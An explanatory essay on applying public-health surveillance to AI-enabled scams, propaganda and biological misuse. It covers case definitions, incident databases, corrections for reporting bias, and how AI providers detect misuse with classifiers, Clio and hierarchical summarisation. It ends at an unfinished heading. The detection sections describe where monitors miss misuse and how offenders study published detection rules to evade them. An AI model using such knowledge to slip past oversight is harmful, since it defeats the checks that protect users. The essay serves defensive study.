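# Public-health methods against AI-enabled scams, biological misuse and propaganda: monitoring, incident response, restricted access and limits on emergency powers

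## What it means to treat AI misuse as a public-health problem

Public health is the work a society does to prevent disease and promote health across a whole population. A health department monitors a city or a country, looks for patterns in who falls ill, and acts on causes that many people share, whereas a doctor treats individual patients. Healthbeat's *Here’s how artificial intelligence could improve public health* (2025) explains that governments employ most public-health workers because most countries regard the work as a form of public safety, like policing and defence, which private markets cannot supply alone.

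AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. Someone may clone a voice to trick a pensioner into handing over her savings, run hundreds of invented personas to push a political message, or ask a model for help in making a pathogen more dangerous. The obvious response is to deal with each case separately, with a company closing an account or the police opening a file. Some researchers now propose handling AI harms more the way health departments handle disease, by counting them, watching for sudden rises, responding through permanent institutions and putting prevention first.

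### How public health works on a population

The continuous part of the work is surveillance, which in public health means collecting and analysing data on a harm in order to act on it. Watching people is a different activity, better called "mass surveillance". The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ties surveillance to two purposes, addressing a defined question and guiding efforts to protect health. A database that nobody acts on does not serve the second purpose, however complete it is.

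CDC's *Lesson 1*, the opening of a course in epidemiology, reduces the method to three steps. The epidemiologist counts cases, divides the count by the size of the population to get a rate, and compares that rate with the rate at another time or in another group. The division matters because a group with more cases can have a lower rate. In 2003 Pennsylvania had over twelve times as many births as Delaware, but Delaware had the higher birth rate. Similarly, the most popular chatbot could have the most scam reports and still be safer per conversation than a less popular one.

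Counting cases of a harm requires a case definition, which is a set of written criteria for deciding whether an event is an instance of that harm. How strict the definition should be depends on its use. The US definition of a suspected case of rubella is any rash over much of the body that comes on suddenly, so it also includes rashes from measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. Health officials accept such false positives for rare and severe diseases such as plague or anthrax, because missing a true case would be worse. An investigator looking for the source of a *Salmonella* outbreak needs a strict definition that includes only patients with laboratory-confirmed infections. Definitions also change as knowledge improves. The CDC published its first definition of SARS in March 2003 and had changed it several times by June.

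CDC's *Lesson 6*, on outbreaks, says that a case definition must leave out the exposure under study. If investigators suspect the west wing of a building, they cannot define a case as illness among people who worked there, because they would have no other group for comparison. Similarly, an agency that counts only AI-generated scams cannot learn whether AI makes scams more common or more costly. It has to count all scams and record AI's role separately.

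An outbreak is more cases than one would expect in a given place and period. The CDC's course divides an outbreak investigation into thirteen steps, from confirming that the rise is real, through finding cases and testing explanations, to control measures and continued surveillance. The order is loose, and control usually starts as soon as investigators know the source and how the disease spreads. Much of the early work is ruling out false alarms. Reports can rise because a reporting procedure changed, news coverage made doctors more attentive, or the population grew. When a disease is severe, agencies sometimes investigate a single case.

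Public-health practitioners also don't wait to understand the mechanism behind a harm before they act. Tempest-Walters (2025) recalls in *Toward AI epidemiology* that John Snow traced disease to contaminated water without knowing of the bacterium, and that Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer decades before anyone could describe the molecular process. This precedent appeals to people who study AI because how large models work remains hard to explain.

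### Three levels of prevention

Health workers sort prevention into three levels, a scheme that *The potential for genomics to help guide preventive strategies in psychiatry* credits to Leavell and Clark (1958). Primary prevention stops a disease from starting, as a vaccine does. Secondary prevention catches it early, as a Pap smear does for cervical cancer. Tertiary prevention limits the damage from an existing disease, as occupational therapy does after a stroke.

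Each level of prevention has examples in AI misuse. At the primary level, researchers and policymakers have proposed keeping biological AI models closed and vetting and monitoring anyone who wants to use them, according to Healthbeat (2026). These limits are meant to keep the tools from attackers. Secondary prevention happens largely inside AI companies. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) cites reports by Microsoft and OpenAI on state-sponsored hackers from North Korea, Iran, Russia and China who misused ChatGPT for phishing, or sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or access. A company that spots such accounts early can close them while the campaign is still running. The clearest example of tertiary prevention comes from banking. Tougher British rules on when banks must reimburse fraud victims took effect in October 2024, and they apply whether or not the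 scammer used AI. Repayment may still leave the psychological injury in place, as the criminologist Michael Levi (2025) observes in *Human, institutional, political and technological factors involved in a public health approach*.

Which level is worth the effort depends partly on who intends the harm. Hoffmann separates misuse, where only the user intends harm, from harm by design, where the developer does too, as with apps that make fake nude pictures of real people. Vetting users can help prevent misuse but not harm by design, because the developer's customers are the people vetting would turn away. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart because they cannot see the underlying model.

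### Scams, propaganda and biological misuse compared

AI-enabled scams use generated text, voices or images to trick people into giving up money or information. Propaganda here mainly means influence operations, which are organised efforts to shift opinion while hiding who is behind them. Biological misuse means using AI to help make or spread a dangerous organism or toxin.

Scams are the only one of these threats that ordinary crime statistics can measure. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* ranks fraud and scams among the most common crimes in the world. Levi reports that surveys in England and Wales find one fraud a year for every 13 adults, and that about one in seven frauds or attempts reaches the police. These figures cover all fraud, whether or not it involves AI. Household surveys could not measure the other threats, because the targets of an influence operation seldom know they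 were targeted and biological attacks are too rare to show up in any sample. The entries below are therefore judgements about the usual course of each threat, except for the frequency of scams.

| | Scams | Propaganda | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Very high: one fraud a year per 13 adults in England and Wales | Common, but with no agreed unit to count | Very rare |
| Worst-case severity | Ruin for a household; large losses in total | Lasting damage to an election or to public trust | Mass death |
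| Speed | Minutes to months | Hours for one fake, months for a campaign | Long preparation, then spread within days or weeks |
| Who sees the first sign | The victim, a bank or a platform | A platform, a researcher or a journalist | An AI company or laboratory supplier before release; a clinician after it |
| How clearly one can recognise a case | Fairly clearly once the victim notices; AI's part is often uncertain | Poorly: the same message may be lawful speech | Illness clearly, by laboratory test; deliberate origin and AI's part much less so |

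These differences determine which public-health tools are useful. Rates and trends suit scams because there are enough of them to count. Biological attacks are too rare for a rate to mean much, so the defence has to resemble the one against plague, with a broad definition of a suspected case and readiness to respond to a single event. For propaganda, even defining a case is difficult.

The table also omits the difference between the people who use AI and the people harmed by its misuse. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from research on air pollution. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, while ambient exposure reaches people through the institutions and information around them, whether they use AI or not. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice may never have opened a chatbot. The AI company's logs then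 cover only the offender, and the bank's records cover only the victim. Parikh and colleagues compare studying AI's health effects from platform data alone to studying smoking with data only from cigarette buyers. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that when AI health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it.

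### Where the proposal comes from

Crime prevention adopted the public-health approach before AI research did. *Prevention of sexual abuse* adapts the CDC's four-step version of this approach: define the problem, identify what raises or lowers the risk, develop and test ways to prevent it, and spread the ones that work. Scotland took a public-health approach to violent crime, with several agencies working together. Levi judges it relatively successful, and parts of England and Wales adopted versions of it. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2023) then commissioned work on extending the approach to fraud by changing the risk factors for becoming a victim or a perpetrator. The policing version follows public health in focusing on whole populations, gathering data before acting and putting prevention before cure. Levi, who led the fraud work, notes that it does not treat crime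 as something that spreads through a population like an infection.

In 2024, Wagner, Doerr and Schmit proposed several public-health ideas for governing AI in general in *AI Governance*. One was harm reduction, the view that a workable measure that reduces harm can be better than an ideal one that faces practical obstacles. Because legislation is slow and AI changes fast, they favoured starting with "soft law", voluntary standards that an industry can revise quickly, and later tying those standards to enforceable law. American regulators already do something similar when they rely on a private body's accreditation standards for hospitals.

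Wagner and colleagues also draw on public-health ethics, which is concerned with when a benefit to many people justifies a burden on some. Medical ethics, by contrast, grew up around the doctor and the patient and relies heavily on individual consent. They cite the World Health Organization's 2017 guidance on surveillance, which weighs the common good, equity, respect for persons and good governance. An AI company that scans millions of conversations for a handful of dangerous ones faces this kind of question even if its users have ticked a consent box.

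Public-health ethics applies to AI misuse better than harm reduction does. Voluntary standards don't influence scammers, but they do influence companies that want to behave well, and the AI company whose product a scammer needs may be one of them. Legislatures have also acted since 2024. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists incident-reporting duties in the European Union and California, with New York's to follow in 2027, but finds all of them narrow.

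Quite different projects followed in 2025 and 2026 under the name AI epidemiology. Tempest-Walters wants hospitals, lenders and similar institutions to record every exchange between a professional and an AI system in eight standard fields, so that patterns of weak advice show up over thousands of cases. That project concerns people acting in good faith, and Tempest-Walters calls it analogous to epidemiology rather than a branch of it, mainly because the measuring instrument is a language model. Parikh and colleagues want to study AI as an influence on health, good or bad. The work on incidents by Mengesha and colleagues and by an overlapping team, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), is closest to misuse. The latter team's *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* includes deepfake fraud and sorts harms into phases from absent to endemic.

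### How far the analogy holds

The data problems in tracking AI misuse closely resemble those in tracking disease. AI systems, like pathogens, reach populations of unknown size, exposure is hard to measure directly, and reports arrive unevenly. Mengesha and colleagues base their case for borrowing from epidemiology on these similarities. A health department combines reports from doctors and laboratories that each see a few patients, and anyone tracking a voice-cloning ring would likewise have to combine reports from victims, banks, phone companies and AI developers. The economic incentives are similar too. Levi found that some social media and financial firms hesitate to share data because competitors would benefit for free from their investment in fraud prevention, which is a standard reason for giving a job to a public body.

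Levi adopts the term "conscious opponents" for offenders who study the defence and work around it. Viruses evolve under pressure, but these offenders can read about a new defence and change their plans the same day. Health agencies publish their case definitions so that everyone counts cases the same way, but a published rule for spotting malicious accounts also shows offenders how to avoid detection. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute counts because a constant reporting bias does less damage to a comparison between two periods. When offenders learn to hide, that bias changes, so a fall in recorded cases may mean either less harm or better hiding. It is also often impossible to recall the tool. Abraham and colleagues write that people had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any authority was in a position to act.

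Propaganda fits the public-health comparison least well. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization popularised the word "infodemic" for an over-abundance of information, some of it accurate and some not. Camargo and Simon (2021), in *Are We Really Living in an ‘Infodemic’?*, objected that an epidemic has a well-defined cause while information has many sources with many aims, that people choose what to believe and share, and that much information is broadcast rather than passed from person to person. They also saw political harm in the comparison, as 18 governments used decrees or emergency laws between January and July 2020 to bring in measures against the "infodemic", some of which could stifle the press. The Skeptic's *Comparing misinformation to a virus is both accurate and useful* defends the comparison on the grounds that mathematical models of spread have been useful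 in misinformation research, and that "prebunking", which exposes people to a weakened falsehood along with its refutation, works somewhat like a vaccine.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different things, so both can be right. A model can accurately predict how a rumour spreads and still be no help in deciding which speakers an authority should be allowed to silence. A defensible case definition for propaganda would have to be based on conduct, such as hiding a sponsor or running a network of fake accounts, and not on whether the message is true or popular.

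Treating AI misusers like disease carriers also raises questions about users' rights. Labelling a user as a likely misuser is an accusation, unlike a measles diagnosis, which usually leads to treatment the patient wants. An innocent biologist who is labelled this way can lose access to a research tool. Finding misusers may also involve reading private conversations, most of them harmless.

Defenders of the analogy have a good answer, though it proves less than it seems to: public health already deals with malice and already restricts people. According to the CDC's outbreak course, the FBI may take charge when investigators suspect bioterrorism. But health investigators then look for a pathogen and its source while the police look for a perpetrator, and the CDC warns that the agencies have to sort out those roles. Quarantine goes further than anything an AI company does to its users, because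 it restricts the movement of people who are not ill but are believed to have been exposed. However, quarantine ends when the incubation period runs out. Suspicion of a user has no natural end, so any time limit has to come from the law, and this difficulty is greatest with emergency powers.

There is less evidence that the approach works than the precedents suggest. Levi considers a public-health approach conceptually right for fraud but finds very little research on what reduces online fraud against the public. Levi also finds that the approach lacks the money and institutional support it would need to be widely adopted.

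## Counting AI-enabled harm when reports are incomplete

Calculating a rate requires a count of cases and the size of the population in which they occur. For AI-enabled scams neither is known, because most victims never report the scam to an official body and AI companies publish little about how much people use their systems. Analysts mostly rely on counts of news reports instead, which can rise sharply even as the risk per use falls.

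### What counts as an AI-enabled scam

Any count starts from a case definition. An agency could use this one: an AI-enabled scam is an event in which someone deceives an identifiable person or organisation to obtain money or personal information, and in which AI-generated or AI-altered text, voice, images or video reaches the target as part of the deception. Each victim of each scheme counts once, and failed attempts go in a separate column. The agency records all scams and grades the evidence for AI's role:

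- Confirmed: an AI company's records, a forensic examination or the offender's confession shows that the offender used AI.
- Probable: the victim saw or heard a particular person, and that person can show that they never made the call or video.
- Possible: the scam is of a type that often involves AI, but nobody has evidence about this case.
- None known: nothing points to AI.

Counts of harm depend heavily on the unit used. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists three months of additions to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. One entry covers 5,000 Swedish investors who lost 500 million kronor to deepfake advertisements. Another covers a grandmother in Florida who lost $200,000. The database counts each entry as one incident, but under the definition above, the first is 5,000 cases and the second is one.

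Some entries report trends and contain no specific case. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second large collection. *AI-Driven Impersonation Scams Cause Record Crypto Losses in 2025* (2026) is a single entry there, covering a 1,400% rise in impersonation scams and $14 billion in losses worldwide. *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) is another, covering fraud across whole regions. Neither has an identifiable victim, so they don't meet the definition.

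The FBI's complaint figures for 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues analysed, show how much the total depends on the definition of AI-enabled fraud. About 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI, with reported losses of $632 million. About 62,000 complaints concerned fake cryptocurrency investments, a kind of fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media, and about 73,000 concerned investment fraud of any kind. The first count misses victims who didn't notice the AI, and using the second means assuming that AI was involved in every case. The FBI first gave AI its own section in the 2025 report, so measuring a trend requires one of the broader counts.

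All three figures leave out people who never complained. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private American complaints organisation. Mengesha and colleagues apply that share to the middle definition and estimate about 1.24 million victims in 2025. Figures for the same country, year and kind of fraud therefore range from 4,400 to over a million.

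### From reports to harm

Once the definition is fixed, the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

reports = exposure × harm per use × share reported

Exposure is how much people use the system. Harm per use is how often a use leads to a case. The share reported is the fraction of cases that reach whoever is counting, so the number of reports can differ greatly from the number of cases.

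| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 4 billion | × 4 |
| Harms per million uses | 2 | 1 | × ½ |
| Total harms | 2,000 | 4,000 | × 2 |
| Share reported | 10% | 25% | × 2.5 |
| Reports | 200 | 1,000 | × 5 |

Harm has doubled, but a journalist who sees only the last row will write that it has grown fivefold. Reports would have doubled too if the share reported had stayed at 10%, but that share seldom stays fixed. Harm per use has halved, but an analyst who knows the number of uses and assumes that victims report as often as before will divide five by four and conclude that each use has become 25% more dangerous. A victim-support service has to plan for twice as many people, while a regulator judging the company's safeguards should look at harm per use.

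Exposure is harder to define for deliberate harm than for accidents. Total chatbot use is a poor denominator for scams, since nearly all of it is innocent. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the right denominator for deepfake investment scams is the number of approaches scammers make, including failed ones. Because nobody has that number, the easy substitute is the number of adults scammers could reach online, about 249 million in the United States, which has hardly changed since 2023. With that denominator, any rise in cases makes each approach look more dangerous, even if scammers are simply making more of them.

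### What the public databases collect and miss

Most attempts to count many types of AI harm start with the AI Incident Database or the OECD monitor, which both rely mainly on news reports. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to be included in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record and disclose it. The database then has to capture the report, and the report has to fall within its scope. If half of the incidents reaching each filter passed it, about one in 64 would enter the database.

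Sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking people with resources is most likely to be recorded. Slow or widely spread harm is often missing, as are some terrorism cases that governments keep quiet for national security reasons. Neither collection usually includes scam calls that a bank stops or dangerous biology questions that an AI company refuses.

Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether each one describes a distinct incident. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the database, it held 1,460 incidents, and 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, most of them after happening to read about an incident. The editors keep out most duplicates and general commentary, but the database's coverage depends on what a fairly small group of people read.

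The count also depends on what the editors look for. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July 2026 reports 148 new entries, including 27 scams and 25 political or influence operations. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* for February to April 2026 reports 16 in the political category. But Atherton had decided to work backwards through local news in Kosovo, and 14 of the 25 later entries concern Kosovo. Without them, the political count would have fallen to 11. Atherton warns readers against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

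The OECD monitor (AIM) collects and sorts events automatically. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it uses a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. A language model then classifies each event as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. Automation gives the monitor far wider coverage, with about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026, but also much more clutter. The software may log one event as several when articles about it appear more than four days apart. Recent hazards on the front page of OECD's *AIM* include a speech by the UN human rights chief and two entries for the same appeal by AI executives to slow development.

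Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor and the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three distinct cases remained after the team removed duplicates and general stories. The AI Incident Database returned 12 matches, but a few of these summarised whole platforms, so the estimated number of harmful conversations behind them ranged from about 10,000 to 110,000. Mengesha and colleagues still regard such databases as reasonable lower bounds for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That seems right for judging whether a harm exists on some scale, but the databases are still unreliable for measuring trends, because the number of duplicates and summary stories can change from year to year.

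The OECD also publishes incidents as a share of all AI news, and says that this share has fallen. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing attention. Both are useful for studying journalism, but the share has the wrong denominator for measuring risk, because more news about product launches would lower it even if the number of scams stayed the same.

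Even so, people want firm statements. In February 2026 Atherton wrote that "deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model", based on 108 new entries about many kinds of harm. One of the entries dated from 2020. Abraham and colleagues recount that four days later *The Guardian* attributed a similar finding to a "study". Atherton's statement may well be true, but the new entries could not establish it.

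### Correcting the counts and choosing a phase

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method meant to give such statements a better basis. The method corrects the monthly count in three steps, and the corrected count then helps experts decide what phase a harm is in.

The first step corrects for delay. Counts for recent months are always too low because some incidents have yet to surface. The team measures how long past incidents took to surface and scales up the latest counts to match, a technique epidemiologists call nowcasting. If only a fifth of a month's incidents usually surface in the time that has passed since then, the software multiplies that month's count by five, the largest correction the team allowed in its deepfake study. The method assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, so a change in editorial habits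 can make its estimates wrong.

Next, the software adjusts for exposure by dividing the number of incidents by a measure of use, such as miles driven. The third step adjusts for media attention. For deepfakes, the team estimated how the number of incidents changed with Google searches for the word "deepfake" and subtracted the part that attention would predict. Months with unusually high search interest had nearly twice as many incidents, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Another difficulty is that people may search for deepfakes because harm has gone up, in which case the adjustment removes part of the increase it was meant to detect.

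The corrected series has a level and a slope, and these point to one of six phases.

| Phase | Pattern | Suited response |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, possibly because nobody could detect them | Horizon scanning |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a low rate | Horizon scanning and early-warning monitoring |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use | Immediate investigation, human review, tighter supervision |
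| Endemic, unmitigated | A high and steady rate that controls have not reduced | Targeted audits, revised codes of practice, sustained enforcement |
| Endemic, mitigated | Incidents continue, but less often and less severely | Keep the controls and watch for a relapse |
| Rare, mitigated | Few and mild incidents | Maintain the controls |

Abraham and colleagues name responses for the first four phases. The last two entries follow from their warning that a harm can worsen again when a control stops working. The aim is to assign scarce investigators to harms that are growing or out of control, and only monitor the rest.

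The numerical criteria separate the phases less cleanly than the table does. A harm with a low but rising rate meets the published criteria for both rare occurrence and rapid expansion, which call for quite different responses. Abraham and colleagues suggest that fewer phases might work better.

### A test against mandatory crash reports

Abraham and colleagues checked the method using self-driving cars. Companies that test these cars in California must report their mileage to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, and any collisions within ten days. The team treated these filings as the closest thing to the truth and asked whether the AI Incident Database alone would have led to the same phases.

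The database held 75 relevant incidents from July 2014 to February 2025. News reports lagged events by 170 days on average, and 57% of months had no recorded incident. In the period both sources covered, the database recorded at most four incidents in a month, while the mandatory filings recorded as many as 22 collisions.

The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of the 85 months compared. Some agreement would happen by luck, and given how often each source used each phase, luck alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over luck two classifications achieve:

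kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the team could learn almost nothing from the database about the phase in the official record.

Part of the failure comes from treating months with no recorded incidents as a phase. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rules classified those months as "no evidenced occurrence". The mandatory record was never in that phase, so none of those months could match. The two sources also agreed in only about a third of the other 39 months. Shifting one series against the other by up to six months never produced a statistically significant correlation, so delay was not the main problem either.

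The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the mandatory record fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the risk measured in the AI Incident Database rose because journalists were writing about Cruise. An official relying on the database would have thought the problem was growing after the cars had stopped operating.

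Abraham and colleagues then analyzed the database as a specialist might. They excluded Tesla's cars, which drive under human supervision, and focused on California. They assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, so big changes in collisions would come from changes in how much the cars drove. They identified three turning points in the reports: Waymo's first recorded incident in February 2016, the arrival of Cruise as a serious competitor by June 2022, and Cruise's exit in October 2023. The last two roughly match the start and end of the period of greatest risk in the mandatory record, whose nearest statistical breaks are in December 2021 and August 2023.

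This is a real but modest improvement on the statistics. The reading recovered changes in exposure but did not show whether a mile in a self-driving car had become safer or more dangerous. The researchers did the reading themselves after working with both records, though they deliberately left out the mileage data. A fairer test would give the news reports to outside experts who had never seen the official figures. Abraham and colleagues describe their contribution as structuring expert judgement without replacing it, and the test supports at least the claim that it does not replace that judgement.

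### Deepfakes without a reliable denominator

Deepfake fraud is closer to the misuse an agency would want to track, but there are no records of it equivalent to the California filings. Abraham and colleagues took 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. They present these as a case study of deepfake-enabled fraud, but they count an early academic demonstration the same as a fraud worth millions. A strict case definition would have separated demonstrations from actual frauds.

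The team estimated exposure using data from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star projects they like. They added up the stars for eight popular face-swapping and voice-cloning projects and halved each star's weight every 24 months, assuming that old tools fall out of use.

After the adjustments, an algorithm detected a lasting shift in the series in March 2022. Measured risk then stayed above its earlier level for all 43 remaining months. Raw counts didn't rise sharply until 2023, so the change seems to have been visible in the corrected series about a year before it reached the headlines. The team concluded that deepfake harm had become endemic without a visible outbreak.

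Stars are the weak point of this method because they show programmers' interest in a program, not how often people use it to make deepfakes. One copy may sit unused while someone uses another to make thousands of fraudulent videos, and commercial services that run on a company's own computers have no stars to count. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

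From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series. The number of stars, used as the denominator, had also grown a great deal, so the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average. In a more finely divided version of the analysis, the rules labelled these months "rare, mitigated", although a fraud squad would not consider 13 news-reported incidents a month rare. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had become less dangerous or the number of stars had simply grown faster than the harm.

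The main finding, that risk moved to a higher level, holds under many changes in the settings, but other parts are less certain. The date of the break moved to September 2021 or February 2022 in some versions. The team links the break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, yet elsewhere in the paper dates Roop's viral surge to 2023. The six-phase rules labelled the risk "mitigated", but the team overrode them and judged it "unmitigated" because no measure had been shown to reduce it.

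Abraham and colleagues also compared risk before and after 22 laws and company policies. A large fall in risk followed TikTok's new rules of August 2020, while international declarations and the EU's AI Act had no measurable effect. They infer that action by platforms can work where broad frameworks cannot. The idea is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the comparison rests on very few incidents. The database was recording about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month when TikTok changed its rules, so the three-month windows before and after the change would typically contain about one incident each.

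### Direction of change between two periods

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha and colleagues compare two periods and look only at whether exposure and harm per exposure rose or fell.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating: monitor closely | Escalating: respond urgently |
| Exposure falls | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect those still affected |

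The earlier invented example would be labelled "mitigating", because use quadrupled while harm per use halved. Total harm still doubled, which is why Mengesha and colleagues insist on reading the label alongside the underlying numbers. A harm that is "concentrating" at a high level can deserve more attention than one that is "escalating" from almost nothing.

To set up a comparison, the analyst first defines who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. For deepfake investment scams, the question is how many of the US residents exposed to online investment scams with deepfake media lose money in a calendar year. The analyst then looks for direct measurements, combines partial sources if there are none, and asks experts for a range if those are missing too. If the top of the experts' range is more than a hundred times the bottom, the analyst gives no answer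 and puts the case in the fifth category, "unclassifiable".

The method also shows how uncertain the result is. The analyst states how far off each estimate could be, and a computer draws many possible values and counts how often each label results. In the study of chatbots and self-harm, which concerns system failure rather than misuse, relevant conversations in the United States rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a harmful response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The method gave "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%, so a decision-maker can see that the leading label is only somewhat better than even.

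Both papers classify self-driving cars, but their labels conflict. Abraham and colleagues' rules put them in "rapid expansion" in February 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used mandatory federal crash reports for the whole country, which rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that mileage more than tripled, so crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and "mitigating" received 91% of the weight. The papers cover different periods and places, but the labels conflict mainly because only Mengesha and colleagues accounted for miles driven. Abraham and colleagues' definition of rapid expansion requires incidents to grow faster than use, but California's mileage data ended in November 2024, so their February label used a raw count. They attribute the rise in that count to larger fleets.

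Unlike a trajectory, a phase gives a sense of how established a harm is and what kind of institution should deal with it, but assigning a phase requires a long and consistent record. For an agency starting now, comparing two periods is safer because it requires less data and lets the analyst decline to answer.

Mengesha and colleagues decline to conclude whether deepfake investment scams are becoming more effective. Cases and attempts both seem to be increasing, and the researchers suspect that attempts are increasing faster, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting the fraud. But they base this on cybersecurity firms' figures that aren't specific to investment scams or to US residents. A survey repeated every year could estimate how many victims there are and what share of them report. Banks, phone companies and platforms could count the attempts they block, which would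 give a minimum for the total number of attempts. With both, an agency could say whether the scams were becoming more effective or only more numerous.

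## Detecting misuse inside an AI service

Surveys and news reports record misuse after someone has noticed the harm. The company that runs an AI model can often detect it sooner, because it has records of users' requests and the model's answers, including refusals. But harmful users are very rare, and many of their requests look ordinary.

Two of the largest AI providers have published outlines of how they search for misuse. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists six steps in *Threat Intelligence*: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, work out who is behind it, close the accounts, improve the safeguards and share the findings. OpenAI follows much the same order for ChatGPT.

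### From a flag to a closed account

Detection usually starts with classifiers, models that label requests, answers or accounts as likely harmful or not. Some check the request before the main model responds, and others check the answer. OpenAI also uses blocklists and hash-matching, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files.

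Safety classifiers typically judge one exchange at a time, and one exchange often contains too little information to identify misuse. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be a developer testing the site or could be running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking interest in their adverts. The difference only appears over hundreds of requests, when the developer has moved on to another page and the click farm is still clicking on adverts. Context can also clear a user who, for example, asks about poisons while drafting a crime novel.

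Anthropic built two tools to find patterns that a classifier misses. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which analyzes conversations from many users together. A model reads each conversation and notes a few attributes, such as the topic. Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the conversations whose numbers are close. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and summary. The software then arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy that an analyst can browse.

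To test Clio, the team wrote 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large provider could afford to run it often.

In one case, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself. Investigators concluded that someone was running the accounts together to produce spam, and closed them. Clio also helps when nobody yet knows what to look for, a problem health departments face when they investigate a cluster of illness that has no diagnosis yet. Anthropic ran it after October 2024, when Claude first became able to operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign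 material, which its rules forbid.

The second tool, hierarchical summarisation, is usually used to examine one account in depth. A model condenses each exchange, which may run to hundreds of pages, into at most a few hundred words. Hundreds of these summaries fit into a single request, so a model can read them together, describe what the account is being used for, assign a level of harm and cite the exchanges that support its conclusion. A reviewer who agrees that the account looks suspicious reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. The random sample is important because the model chose its citations to support its conclusion.

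Anthropic's staff judged 96% of the summaries of single exchanges accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether there was harm. The tool also flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, even though its instructions did not cover them. Apart from the work of known testers, the worst misuse Sumers and colleagues found was a small amount of advertising spam.

That was in the first months of AI computer use, and agents now do far more on their own. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that agents that operate a computer are substantially harder to monitor than chatbots. An agent's record consists largely of clicks and commands, and the user may have stated the purpose only once or not at all.

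Human reviewers at OpenAI normally make the next decision. They see the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss the case, pass it on for closer review or find a violation. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Linking accounts makes a ban more effective, but if a link is wrong, one mistake affects several people. Users can appeal, and the company reviews the decision.

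The provider then uses these cases to improve its safeguards. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged each group of conversations with a separate model's rating of how concerning the group was. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements showed where the classifiers needed work. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters, and had missed many translations of sexually explicit text.

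Providers also pass some findings to governments, other companies and the public. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and several cases of biological misuse. Other providers that read about such a case can search their own records for the same pattern.

### Why most alarms are false

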